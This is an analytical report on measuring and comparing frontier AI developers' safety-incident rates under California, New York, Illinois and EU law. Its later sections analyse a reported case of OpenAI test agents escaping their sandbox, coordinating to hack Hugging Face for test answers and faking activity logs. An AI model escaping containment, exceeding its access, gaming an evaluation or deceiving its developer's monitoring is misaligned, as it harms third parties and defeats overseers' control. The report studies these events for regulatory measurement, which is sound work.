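# Choosing exposure measures for comparing frontier AI developers' incident reports

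## Why a count of incident reports needs a denominator

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (a model built on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53, similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report certain safety incidents to public authorities. As reports accumulate, regulators and analysts will want to use them to compare developers. A fair comparison requires dividing each developer's incident count by an exposure measure, or denominator, that represents how much opportunity there was for incidents to happen.

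Suppose developer A files four incident reports in a year and developer B files eight. B's models may be less safe, or B may have twice as much business, better monitoring, or lawyers who advise reporting in doubtful cases. The counts alone give no reason to prefer one of these explanations over another.

The number of reports an authority should expect is a product of four quantities:

**expected reports = true incident rate × exposure × detection share × reporting share**

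Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a given kind of incident to occur in a given period. The true incident rate is the number of incidents, in the legal sense, that occur per unit of exposure. The detection share is the fraction of those incidents that the developer notices, and the reporting share is the fraction of noticed, reportable incidents that it reports. Multiplying these four quantities gives the expected number of reports, but small counts can differ considerably from the expected number by chance. If two identical developers file twelve reports between them, the split will be eight to four or more uneven about 39 percent of the time.

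Suppose developer A's models cause 2.5 incidents per million uses, or 25 incidents over 10 million uses. A notices 40 percent of the incidents, which is ten, and reports 40 percent of those, which is four. Developer B would file eight reports if it differed from A only in having double the incident rate, double the uses, double the share of incidents noticed, or double the share of noticed incidents reported.

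| | Incidents per million uses | Uses (millions) | Detection share | Reporting share | Reports | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2.5 | 10 | 40% | 40% | 4 | 0.4 |
| B, with models that fail twice as often | 5 | 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 | 0.8 |
| B, with twice the use | 2.5 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 8 | 0.4 |
| B, noticing twice the share | 2.5 | 10 | 80% | 40% | 8 | 0.8 |
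| B, reporting twice the share | 2.5 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 8 | 0.8 |

Dividing the number of reports by exposure cancels out exposure but leaves the other three factors unchanged. If B has more reports because its models are used more, its rate will match A's. In the other cases, B still looks twice as bad as A, even though its models are worse in only one of them.

The developer with the lower true incident rate can even rank as the worse one. Suppose B has half of A's true incident rate and the same 10 million uses, but notices 80 percent of its incidents and reports every one it notices. B then files ten reports to A's four. Because their exposures are equal, no denominator corrects the ranking, and a regulator that ranked developers by this rate would penalise B for noticing and reporting more of its incidents.

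Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms means nothing without a denominator, defined as the total number of opportunities for a harm to occur. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Santoro treats autonomous vehicles as the one AI field largely free of this problem, since regulators can divide crashes by miles driven and compare companies, places and periods.

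In other fields the right unit is harder to find. Nearly every large American employer uses software to screen job applicants, but the useful denominator would be the number of hiring decisions the software influences, which no authority collects. For hospitals, Santoro considers three candidates: every output of a model, every clinical decision a model informs, and every patient encounter in which a model is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms could give a rate per output hundreds of times lower than the rate per encounter.

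Santoro's four explanations for a doubled count correspond to the four factors in the product, and a good denominator would settle only the one about deployment. His claim that the missing denominator is the most important unsolved measurement challenge in AI governance is therefore stronger than the arithmetic supports.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make a similar argument from epidemiology, where investigators also work with populations of unknown size and patchy reporting. They argue that raw counts mix how likely incidents are to be observed and reported, how widely systems are deployed, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. It helps to separate detection from reporting, because monitoring raises the share of incidents detected, while legal duties, penalties and advice from counsel affect the share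 of those that are reported.

Their trial case shows how unreliable a raw count can be. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Entries rose sixfold, while estimated cases rose at least five-thousandfold. Three of the twelve entries were composite narratives, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so one company's decision to publish a figure may account for much of the increase in estimated cases.

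Mengesha and colleagues respond by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. They give no estimate where the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Trends have an advantage because, if a developer notices and reports the same 16 percent of its incidents in both years, that share cancels when an analyst divides one year's rate by the other's. Comparing A with B requires the stronger assumption that both firms notice and report the same share of their incidents, and there is little reason to expect that of companies with different monitoring and different lawyers.

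The limited evidence available suggests that detection can be far from complete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. A company relying only on its monitors would have missed those incidents, and the total excludes any that nobody noticed. The share could be higher or lower for the rare, grave events covered by the frontier laws.

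### Who reports to whom

The three state laws all make critical safety incidents reportable. These cover certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The EU uses a different category, the serious incident, so European and American counts do not measure the same thing. The table draws on SB 53's reporting section as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European row follows the AI Act and the account in Mengesha and colleagues.

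| Law | Reports go to | Time limit | Duty applies from | First anonymised summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
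| SB 315, Illinois | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
| AI Act, Article 55, EU | European AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 | None required |

In each of the three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

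Of the state duties, only California's is already in force. The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits start later still, on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

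Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Article 73 covers AI systems in high-risk uses, and reports under it go to national authorities. Santoro dates the Act's incident reporting to August 2026, but that was the original date for Article 73. The chapter containing Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no rule requires the European authorities to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

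It is uncertain how many of the incidents developers notice are reported to California. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Voluntary disclosure adds little information, since only three of thirteen companies studied by a Stanford University group regularly produce incident reports, CalMatters reported.

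A lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety in these conditions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July about several developers, including Meta, that had disclosed no containment failures. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A denominator does little to clarify a count of zero, since zero divided by any exposure is zero, whether the developer had no incidents, noticed none or reported none.

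New York may fine a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report, so they may well report a smaller share of their incidents.

SB 53 may change. OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that the state still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. On 7 December 2026 the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced a bill called the ASSURE Act. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would cover more companies, extend the state's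 rules on model development and place outside auditors in major AI companies. The bill is still a proposal, and the duties in the table do not depend on it.

### Who could compute a rate

None of the four laws expressly requires a developer to include a usage figure, which could serve as a denominator, in its incident report. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use, meaning the developer's own running of its models. New York requires the same four items. Illinois prescribes them for its reporting form, but the clause that binds developers omits internal use, which could leave an analyst unable to separate incidents in a company's own research from incidents among its customers. Article 55 calls for relevant information about the incident and possible corrective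 measures.

Computing a named developer's incident rate requires its incident count and its exposure for the same period and activity. The developer has both. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) knows each developer's count by name because developers file through the confidential portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but it relies on exposure figures that the developer volunteers or has published.

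Outsiders have even less access, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, and New York and Illinois have equivalent exemptions. The California office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but a journalist or academic cannot obtain them by request. Outsiders get only an annual summary, which must be anonymised and aggregated and must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* schedules the first summary for 1 January 2027.

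Suppose the summary records twelve incidents, and public sources show that A's models had 10 million uses and B's had 20 million. An outsider can compute a combined rate of 0.4 reported incidents per million uses, but not the rate for each company. A might have had four incidents and B eight, which would give them the same rate, or A might have had all twelve, a rate of 1.2 per million, and B none.

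Even the pooled rate needs careful interpretation, because the summary's total can include events that no developer reported. The summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed, and the office may review reports from the public as well as from developers. From January 2027, a developer may also have to report the same event to California, New York and Illinois, so adding the three states' totals would count that event three times.

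A regulator could seek usage figures through filings under state law. California, New York and Illinois all provide for large frontier developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and developers could send a usage figure with them. New York has a stronger basis for asking. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The Act names only identities, addresses, owners and contacts, but the quoted phrase may be broad enough to cover usage. The developer renews the statement only every two years, or when ownership or the filed information changes materially, so an annual incident rate would need figures more often than the filing cycle guarantees.

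## Defining the incident and the opportunity for it

A usage figure is a suitable denominator only if it measures the activity in which incidents occur. An analyst therefore must start with the legal definition of an incident and work out what a person, a customer's software or a model has to be doing for one to happen.

### California's four categories

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy held in an archive of AI laws:

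1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or removes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

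A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or to do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

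These thresholds are uneven. A loss of control that injured one person would be reportable, while one that destroyed $900 million of property and hurt nobody would fall outside the first three categories. The statute also does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques," so two developers could classify the same event differently in good faith.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models and only encourages them to report those involving smaller models, so the denominator for required reports should exclude use of the smaller models. If a developer handles 90 percent of its traffic with a model below the legal threshold, dividing its required reports by all its traffic makes its incident rate look like a tenth of its actual value.

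*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An analyst can therefore use one set of categories for all three states.

### The European categories

The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

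- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In Europe, a single death is enough for a serious incident, even if its link to the system is indirect. If a chatbot's replies contributed to one user's suicide, for example, the death could qualify. In California, it would be reportable only if it also involved stolen weights, loss of control or one of the other special conditions.

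The European reporting duties in Article 55, for general-purpose models, and Article 73, for high-risk systems, both use this definition. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the Act, details the Article 55 duty. The draft guidance announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers only Article 73. The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

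The table compares the Code's deadlines for an initial report with those in *Article 73*, a copy of the legal text published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

| Result | Code of Practice: general-purpose models | Article 73: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
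| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3 does not list them among the results that make an incident serious. The Code gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own wording. A developer could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed results, such as serious harm to property, while a more cautious competitor reports every serious breach.

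For now, Article 55 is the more useful source of European reports on frontier developers. Recent amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems listed in the AI Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems that are products or safety components of regulated products.

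Europe also covers more models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company may therefore need one exposure figure for its European reports and a smaller one, covering fewer models, for its Californian reports.

### What must be happening for each incident to occur

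Each category of incident requires a particular kind of activity. Some can arise only while a model is running as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Others can start when nobody is using the model.

| Category | Activity that creates the opportunity |
|---|---|
| California: weight theft causing death or injury | Weights sitting in storage or on servers, followed by someone misusing them |
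| California: catastrophic harm through weapons assistance | A person conversing with the model, or a customer's system passing on its help |
| California: catastrophic harm through unsupervised crime or evasion of control | A customer's system acting, or an agent running inside the company |
| California: loss of control causing death or injury | A customer's system acting, or an agent running inside the company |
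| California: deception of the developer | A model running under the developer's controls or monitoring, most obviously an agent inside the company |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | A person conversing, or a customer's system acting, for example in a clinic |
| EU: disruption of critical infrastructure | A customer's system acting, an agent escaping from the company, or a person using the model to attack |
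| EU: infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | A customer's system making or influencing decisions about people |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | A customer's system or an internal agent acting, or a person following the model's advice |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | An agent running, a person using the model to attack, or weights sitting in storage |

No single usage figure suits every type of incident. A developer could double the number of conversations its models handle without making its stored weights any easier to steal, and a developer with no customers could still lose control of an agent in its own laboratory. Weight theft is especially hard to match to a usage figure because the harm happens after the theft, possibly while someone else runs the stolen copy on computers that the developer's usage records don't cover.

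### Writing the question before choosing the number

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT that requires an analyst to state the opportunity before counting anything. Its parts are the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The resulting question is "Among subjects with this opportunity, how many risk events occur per period?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the numerator.

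In the trial case on chatbots and self-harm, the subject and opportunity are conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a harmful response. Besides a count of database entries, the case includes estimates of about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million, respectively, involved a harmful response. The number of conversations with a harmful response rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60 to 33 percent.

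Those estimates cannot rank developers, because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot company. The example also counts poor replies, most of which would not be legal incidents. A question that fits the EU definition needs a different risk event:

> When people in the EU seek help from developer A's general-purpose models with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, how many of those conversations directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health each calendar year?

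The opportunity for this incident is a conversation about self-harm, and these are a small share of all conversations. Suppose they make up one in a thousand of developer A's conversations and one in a hundred of developer B's, perhaps because B sells a companion app. If both developers handle them equally well, B will have ten times A's rate of incidents per conversation, but the same rate per conversation about self-harm.

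A question can also be too narrow. Few reports would fully match a question limited to teenagers and completed suicides, but many would partially match it, such as those involving adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should revise the question.

An agent incident needs a different subject and a different opportunity:

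> How many agent runs per quarter lead to unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, counting only runs that developer A starts for its own training, evaluation or staff work and in which the agent can use tools on a networked computer?

An agent run is one execution of a task, from start to stop. The phrase "on a networked computer" is deliberately broad so that it includes runs in which an agent found a way online that the developer had not intended. If the question covered only runs with permitted internet access, such an escape would add an incident to the numerator, but its run would be missing from the denominator.

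This question counts intrusions, which are not a separate category under SB 53. To count deception incidents under SB 53, an analyst would instead define the risk event using the wording of the fourth category. The exposure should then exclude evaluations designed to elicit deception, because deception in those evaluations is not reportable under that category.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

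The best-documented agent incident so far shows how hard it can be to apply these definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. It had turned off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers, apparently without any human expressly telling them to.

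*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of agent incidents, reconstructs the chronology. An agent left a first note for other agents on an internal service on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour later that month. The intrusion took place between 10 and 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

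The timeframe is complicated because the warning signs fall in the second quarter of the year and the intrusion in the third. SB 53 requires a report to give a single incident date, whereas the Code requires start and end dates. An analyst could assign each incident to the period in which the harm occurred, provided they apply the same rule to every developer and use an exposure figure that covers the same period.

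#### California

An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That describes the law fairly, but it doesn't identify which part of the definition the hack failed to meet.

Arnold and Llerena rule out the definition's first three categories because those require injury, death or catastrophic damage. They divide the remaining category, deception of the developer, into three elements.

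The agents may have used deceptive techniques, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. Another interpretation is that they simply used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not clear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, outside investigators working within limits agreed with OpenAI found in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding strengthens the case for deception.

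SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion, because nothing suggests that OpenAI designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED, however, read the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

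They regard materially increased catastrophic risk as the hardest element to satisfy, because the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. This is the state's best argument, but it is not conclusive. The element concerns what the event shows about future risk, and the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction after evading their developer's controls. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of behaviour. It remains uncertain whether the episode made harm to more than 50 people, or a loss above $1 billion, materially more likely.

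Reasonable lawyers could therefore disagree about whether to report such an event, and a difference between two developers' counts may reflect only that disagreement. An analyst who accepts the state's conclusion can still record the intrusion as a near miss, an event that could have become a reportable incident but did not meet the legal threshold. Near misses should be counted separately, because adding a voluntarily disclosed near miss to a company's legally required reports would penalise the company for disclosing it.

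OpenAI has proposed changing the threshold. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web, its proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet this definition. Arnold and Llerena would go further and make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody suffers harm.

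Either change would make more events reportable even if models behaved the same way. An analyst could not compare rates from before and after an amendment unless the earlier data also included the newly reportable events.

#### The European Union

In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers research. Article 3 of the Act excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI over the intrusion and Anthropic over similar incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers say the exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

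Others think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Several texts support this view. Article 55, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces it, requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before it reaches the market.

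These texts offer limited support because a recital only guides interpretation and the Code is voluntary, so neither can easily override a definition in the Act. Article 55 is binding, but it applies only to models that meet the definition. The case for the exemption is therefore strongest for the unreleased research model that carried out most of the intrusion. It would be much weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already placed that model on the European market.

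The Commission has not settled the question. A spokesperson said in early December that it was still assessing both companies' replies to its requests for information, and Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The answer will affect exposure figures as well as the incident count. European exposure figures should leave out test runs of models not yet on the market if the exemption covers internal testing, and include them if it doesn't.

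### One incident or seven hundred

Analysts who agree that the intrusion was reportable might still disagree about how many incidents to count. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The count could be one for the intrusion, two for the models, or about 700 for the participating agents.

Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a specified norm by a single agent or one coordinated set of agents. By that rule, the intrusion is one incident. They also describe four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems during security exercises, each involving a single running copy of a model. The choice of unit therefore reverses the ranking even before the counts are divided by any exposure measure. Anthropic has four incidents to OpenAI's one under their definition,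 but OpenAI has about 700 to Anthropic's four if each participating agent is counted separately.

The laws give little help in deciding what counts as one incident. SB 53's fourth category describes "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques", so each model could count as a separate incident, however many copies were running. The Code lets a developer include similar serious incidents in its report on the first if they occur within the reporting deadlines. There may therefore be fewer European reports than incidents, and the gap may vary between developers.

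The numerator and denominator also need compatible units. Suppose a developer starts one million internal agent runs in a quarter, and 700 of them take part in a single coordinated intrusion. The rate is one incident per million runs, or 700 participating runs per million. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often an intrusion occurs and the second measures how many runs take part in one.

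Treating the 700 agents as independent events would also make the estimate look more precise than it is. A standard 95 percent interval for the expected number of events runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 when one is observed, and from about 650 to 750 when 700 independent events are observed. Because the agents were exchanging messages and pooling their work, their actions provide far less evidence about how often intrusions start than 700 separate intrusions would.

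The figure of 1,200 is better understood as a measure of opportunity. Not every agent that found the board took part, and Lemieux and Abouzeid quote agents that refused because the attack was "clearly unethical". If all the participants came from the board, about 58 percent of the agents that found it took part. That percentage measures how often agents took part after finding the board, not how often a run of any kind leads to an intrusion.

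The most defensible main unit for comparing developers is one connected chain of events, recorded with the numbers of agents, models and affected organisations. A single containment failure is then not counted as hundreds of separate failures, and readers can still distinguish an incident involving one agent from one involving 700.

Analysts still need a rule for deciding where one incident ends and the next begins. OpenAI rebuilt the service hosting the message board after an outage on 4 July, which erased the board, and agents re-established it on 8 July. One analyst might treat the activity before and after the outage as a single incident, while another might count a second incident from 8 July. A regulator could specify that a new incident begins when agents resume their activity after the developer has verified that it contained the earlier activity, or when they harm another organisation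 through an unconnected route. The regulator should publish the rule before developers file their reports, so that they cannot choose the boundary that gives the lowest count.

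## Tests that a good exposure measure must pass

To price a policy, insurers choose a denominator called an exposure base, a countable unit that rises and falls with the losses they expect to pay. Car insurers use the car-year (one car insured for twelve months), and insurers that cover workplace injuries use the employer's payroll. An exposure base only approximates the real exposure. Bouska (1989) points out in *Exposure Bases Revisited* that a car has almost no chance of a collision during an hour in a locked garage and a high one during an hour on a crowded street with a drunk driver, but its insurer counts both hours the same.

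Werner and Modlin's textbook on setting insurance rates gives three criteria for an exposure base. The base should be directly proportional to expected loss. It should be practical, meaning objective and cheap to obtain and verify. It should also take account of any base the industry already uses. McClenahan's *Ratemaking* (2001) gives a similar list and adds that the base should respond to changes in exposure.

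Adapted to incident reports, these criteria lead to five tests:

1. Expected incidents rise in proportion to the measure.
2. The measure covers the activity in which the incident arises.
3. It means the same thing at every firm.
4. It keeps its meaning over time.
5. Someone other than the developer can check it.

### Proportionality

A simple incident rate assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the incidents. A more general form is:

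**expected incidents = a × E^b**

Here E is the exposure measure, *a* reflects how prone the developer's models are to incidents, and *b* describes how incidents grow with scale. Dividing incidents by E gives a rate of a × E^(b−1). When *b* is 1, the rate equals *a*, so two developers with equally safe models get the same rate whatever their size. For any other value of *b*, the rate depends partly on size.

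Suppose developer A has 25 million uses and developer B has 100 million, and their models are equally safe. In the table, *a* always takes the value that gives A ten incidents.

| b | A's incidents | B's incidents | A's rate per million uses | B's rate per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 160 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

When *b* is 0.5, incidents grow with the square root of use. B has four times A's use but only twice its incidents, so dividing by use makes B look twice as safe purely because it is larger. A developer with 100 times A's use would look ten times as safe. Dividing by the square root of use removes this distortion, since 10 ÷ √25 and 20 ÷ √100 both equal 2.

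The Highway Safety Manual's *Fundamentals* (2009) warns that using crash rates wrongly assumes a linear relationship between crashes and exposure. In its example, traffic on a quiet rural road triples while crashes only double (a *b* of about 0.63), so the crash rate falls by a third although nobody has made the road safer.

The value of *b* can also exceed 1. *Modeling Intersection Crash Counts and Traffic Volume* (Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), 1997) describes miles travelled as a plausible measure for cars running off the road, but not for head-on collisions. A head-on collision requires two vehicles to meet, and the number of such encounters on a stretch of road grows with the square of the miles travelled on it. If the road network grows in step with traffic, the number of encounters is proportional to miles.

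AI incidents could grow more slowly or faster than in proportion to exposure. If a developer fixes a flaw for all its users after the first incident, further use adds fewer incidents than it would under proportionality. If incidents arise when agents influence one another, as on the message board in the Hugging Face case, doubling the number of agents in a shared environment roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could interact. Keeping the agents in separate environments of a fixed size would bring *b* back towards 1. For theft of stored weights, *b* may be close to zero if the measure is customer use.

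Estimating *b* is difficult even with plentiful data. FHWA modeled how crash counts at junctions with traffic signals in one Michigan county depended on the traffic on the two crossing roads. One statistical method implied that doubling the traffic on both roads would raise crashes by about 62 percent, while another implied that it would more than double them. An analyst with a handful of incident reports from each developer is very unlikely to estimate *b* any better.

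The analyst can still calculate how far *b* would have to fall to reverse a ranking. Suppose A has four incidents in 10 million uses and B has six in 20 million. B has the lower simple rate, at 0.3 incidents per million uses against A's 0.4. The ranking reverses if *b* is below log(6/4) ÷ log(20/10), or about 0.58. A value that low is plausible, so the analyst should not present B as safer on these figures, even before allowing for chance.

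### Coverage

The denominator should include all the activity in which the counted incidents could arise, and nothing else. For example, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles serious enough for a person to report to the police. Waymo had published its mileage only for driving without a human driver in the vehicle, about 50 million miles. Sixty-four of the crashes happened in that kind of driving, a rate of about 1.3 per million miles. The other 25 happened under human supervision, so dividing all 89 by the driverless miles would have overstated the driverless rate by 39 percent.

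An AI developer's rate would have the same error if the numerator included incidents in its own research but the denominator included only its customers' use. The numerator and denominator must also cover the same period. In McClenahan's method, a twelve-month policy that starts on 1 July contributes only half a car-year to that calendar year. Similarly, a model released on 1 October should contribute only three months of use to that year.

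When no suitable figure exists, analysts may settle for one that measures something else. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an exposure measure for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The measure is based on the stars given to eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with older stars discounted. Stars reflect interest in the tools, not how many fakes people make or how many victims see them. Abraham and colleagues accept that their deepfake results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

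### The same meaning at every firm

Payroll is an exposure measure whose unit differs between companies, because a dollar pays for less work where wages are higher. Suppose two employers each have 20 injuries in a million hours of work, but one pays $20 an hour and the other $40. Their injury rates per hour are identical. Per million dollars of payroll, the first has one injury and the second has half an injury, so the better-paying employer looks twice as safe.

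Werner and Modlin recount that in the 1980s there was strong pressure to replace payroll with hours worked for medical coverage, because payroll was unfair to unionised companies with higher pay. Insurers kept payroll, partly because they feared the transition, and adjusted other parts of their formulas instead. Payroll has one advantage for insurers because compensation for injured workers rises with wages, but this doesn't help a regulator comparing numbers of incidents.

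Numerators can fail this test too. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles says in its announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that these reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". A company that tells its drivers to intervene early will report more interventions than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars drive equally well.

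### The same meaning over time

Insurers use sales as the exposure base for injuries caused by products because manufacturers know how many products they sell each year, but not how many are still in use. Werner and Modlin note that sales work better for a cup of coffee than for a lawnmower, which people use for years. If a lawnmower manufacturer's sales halve, its older mowers will still injure people, so injuries per sale will rise even though the mowers are no more dangerous. Downloads of an AI model would have the same weakness, since people can run a copy long after downloading it.

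California's mileage figures had a related problem. The California DMV reported more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, but that total excluded driving under the permits companies need for commercial service. A company's test mileage could therefore fall as it moved into commercial service, even while its total driving rose.

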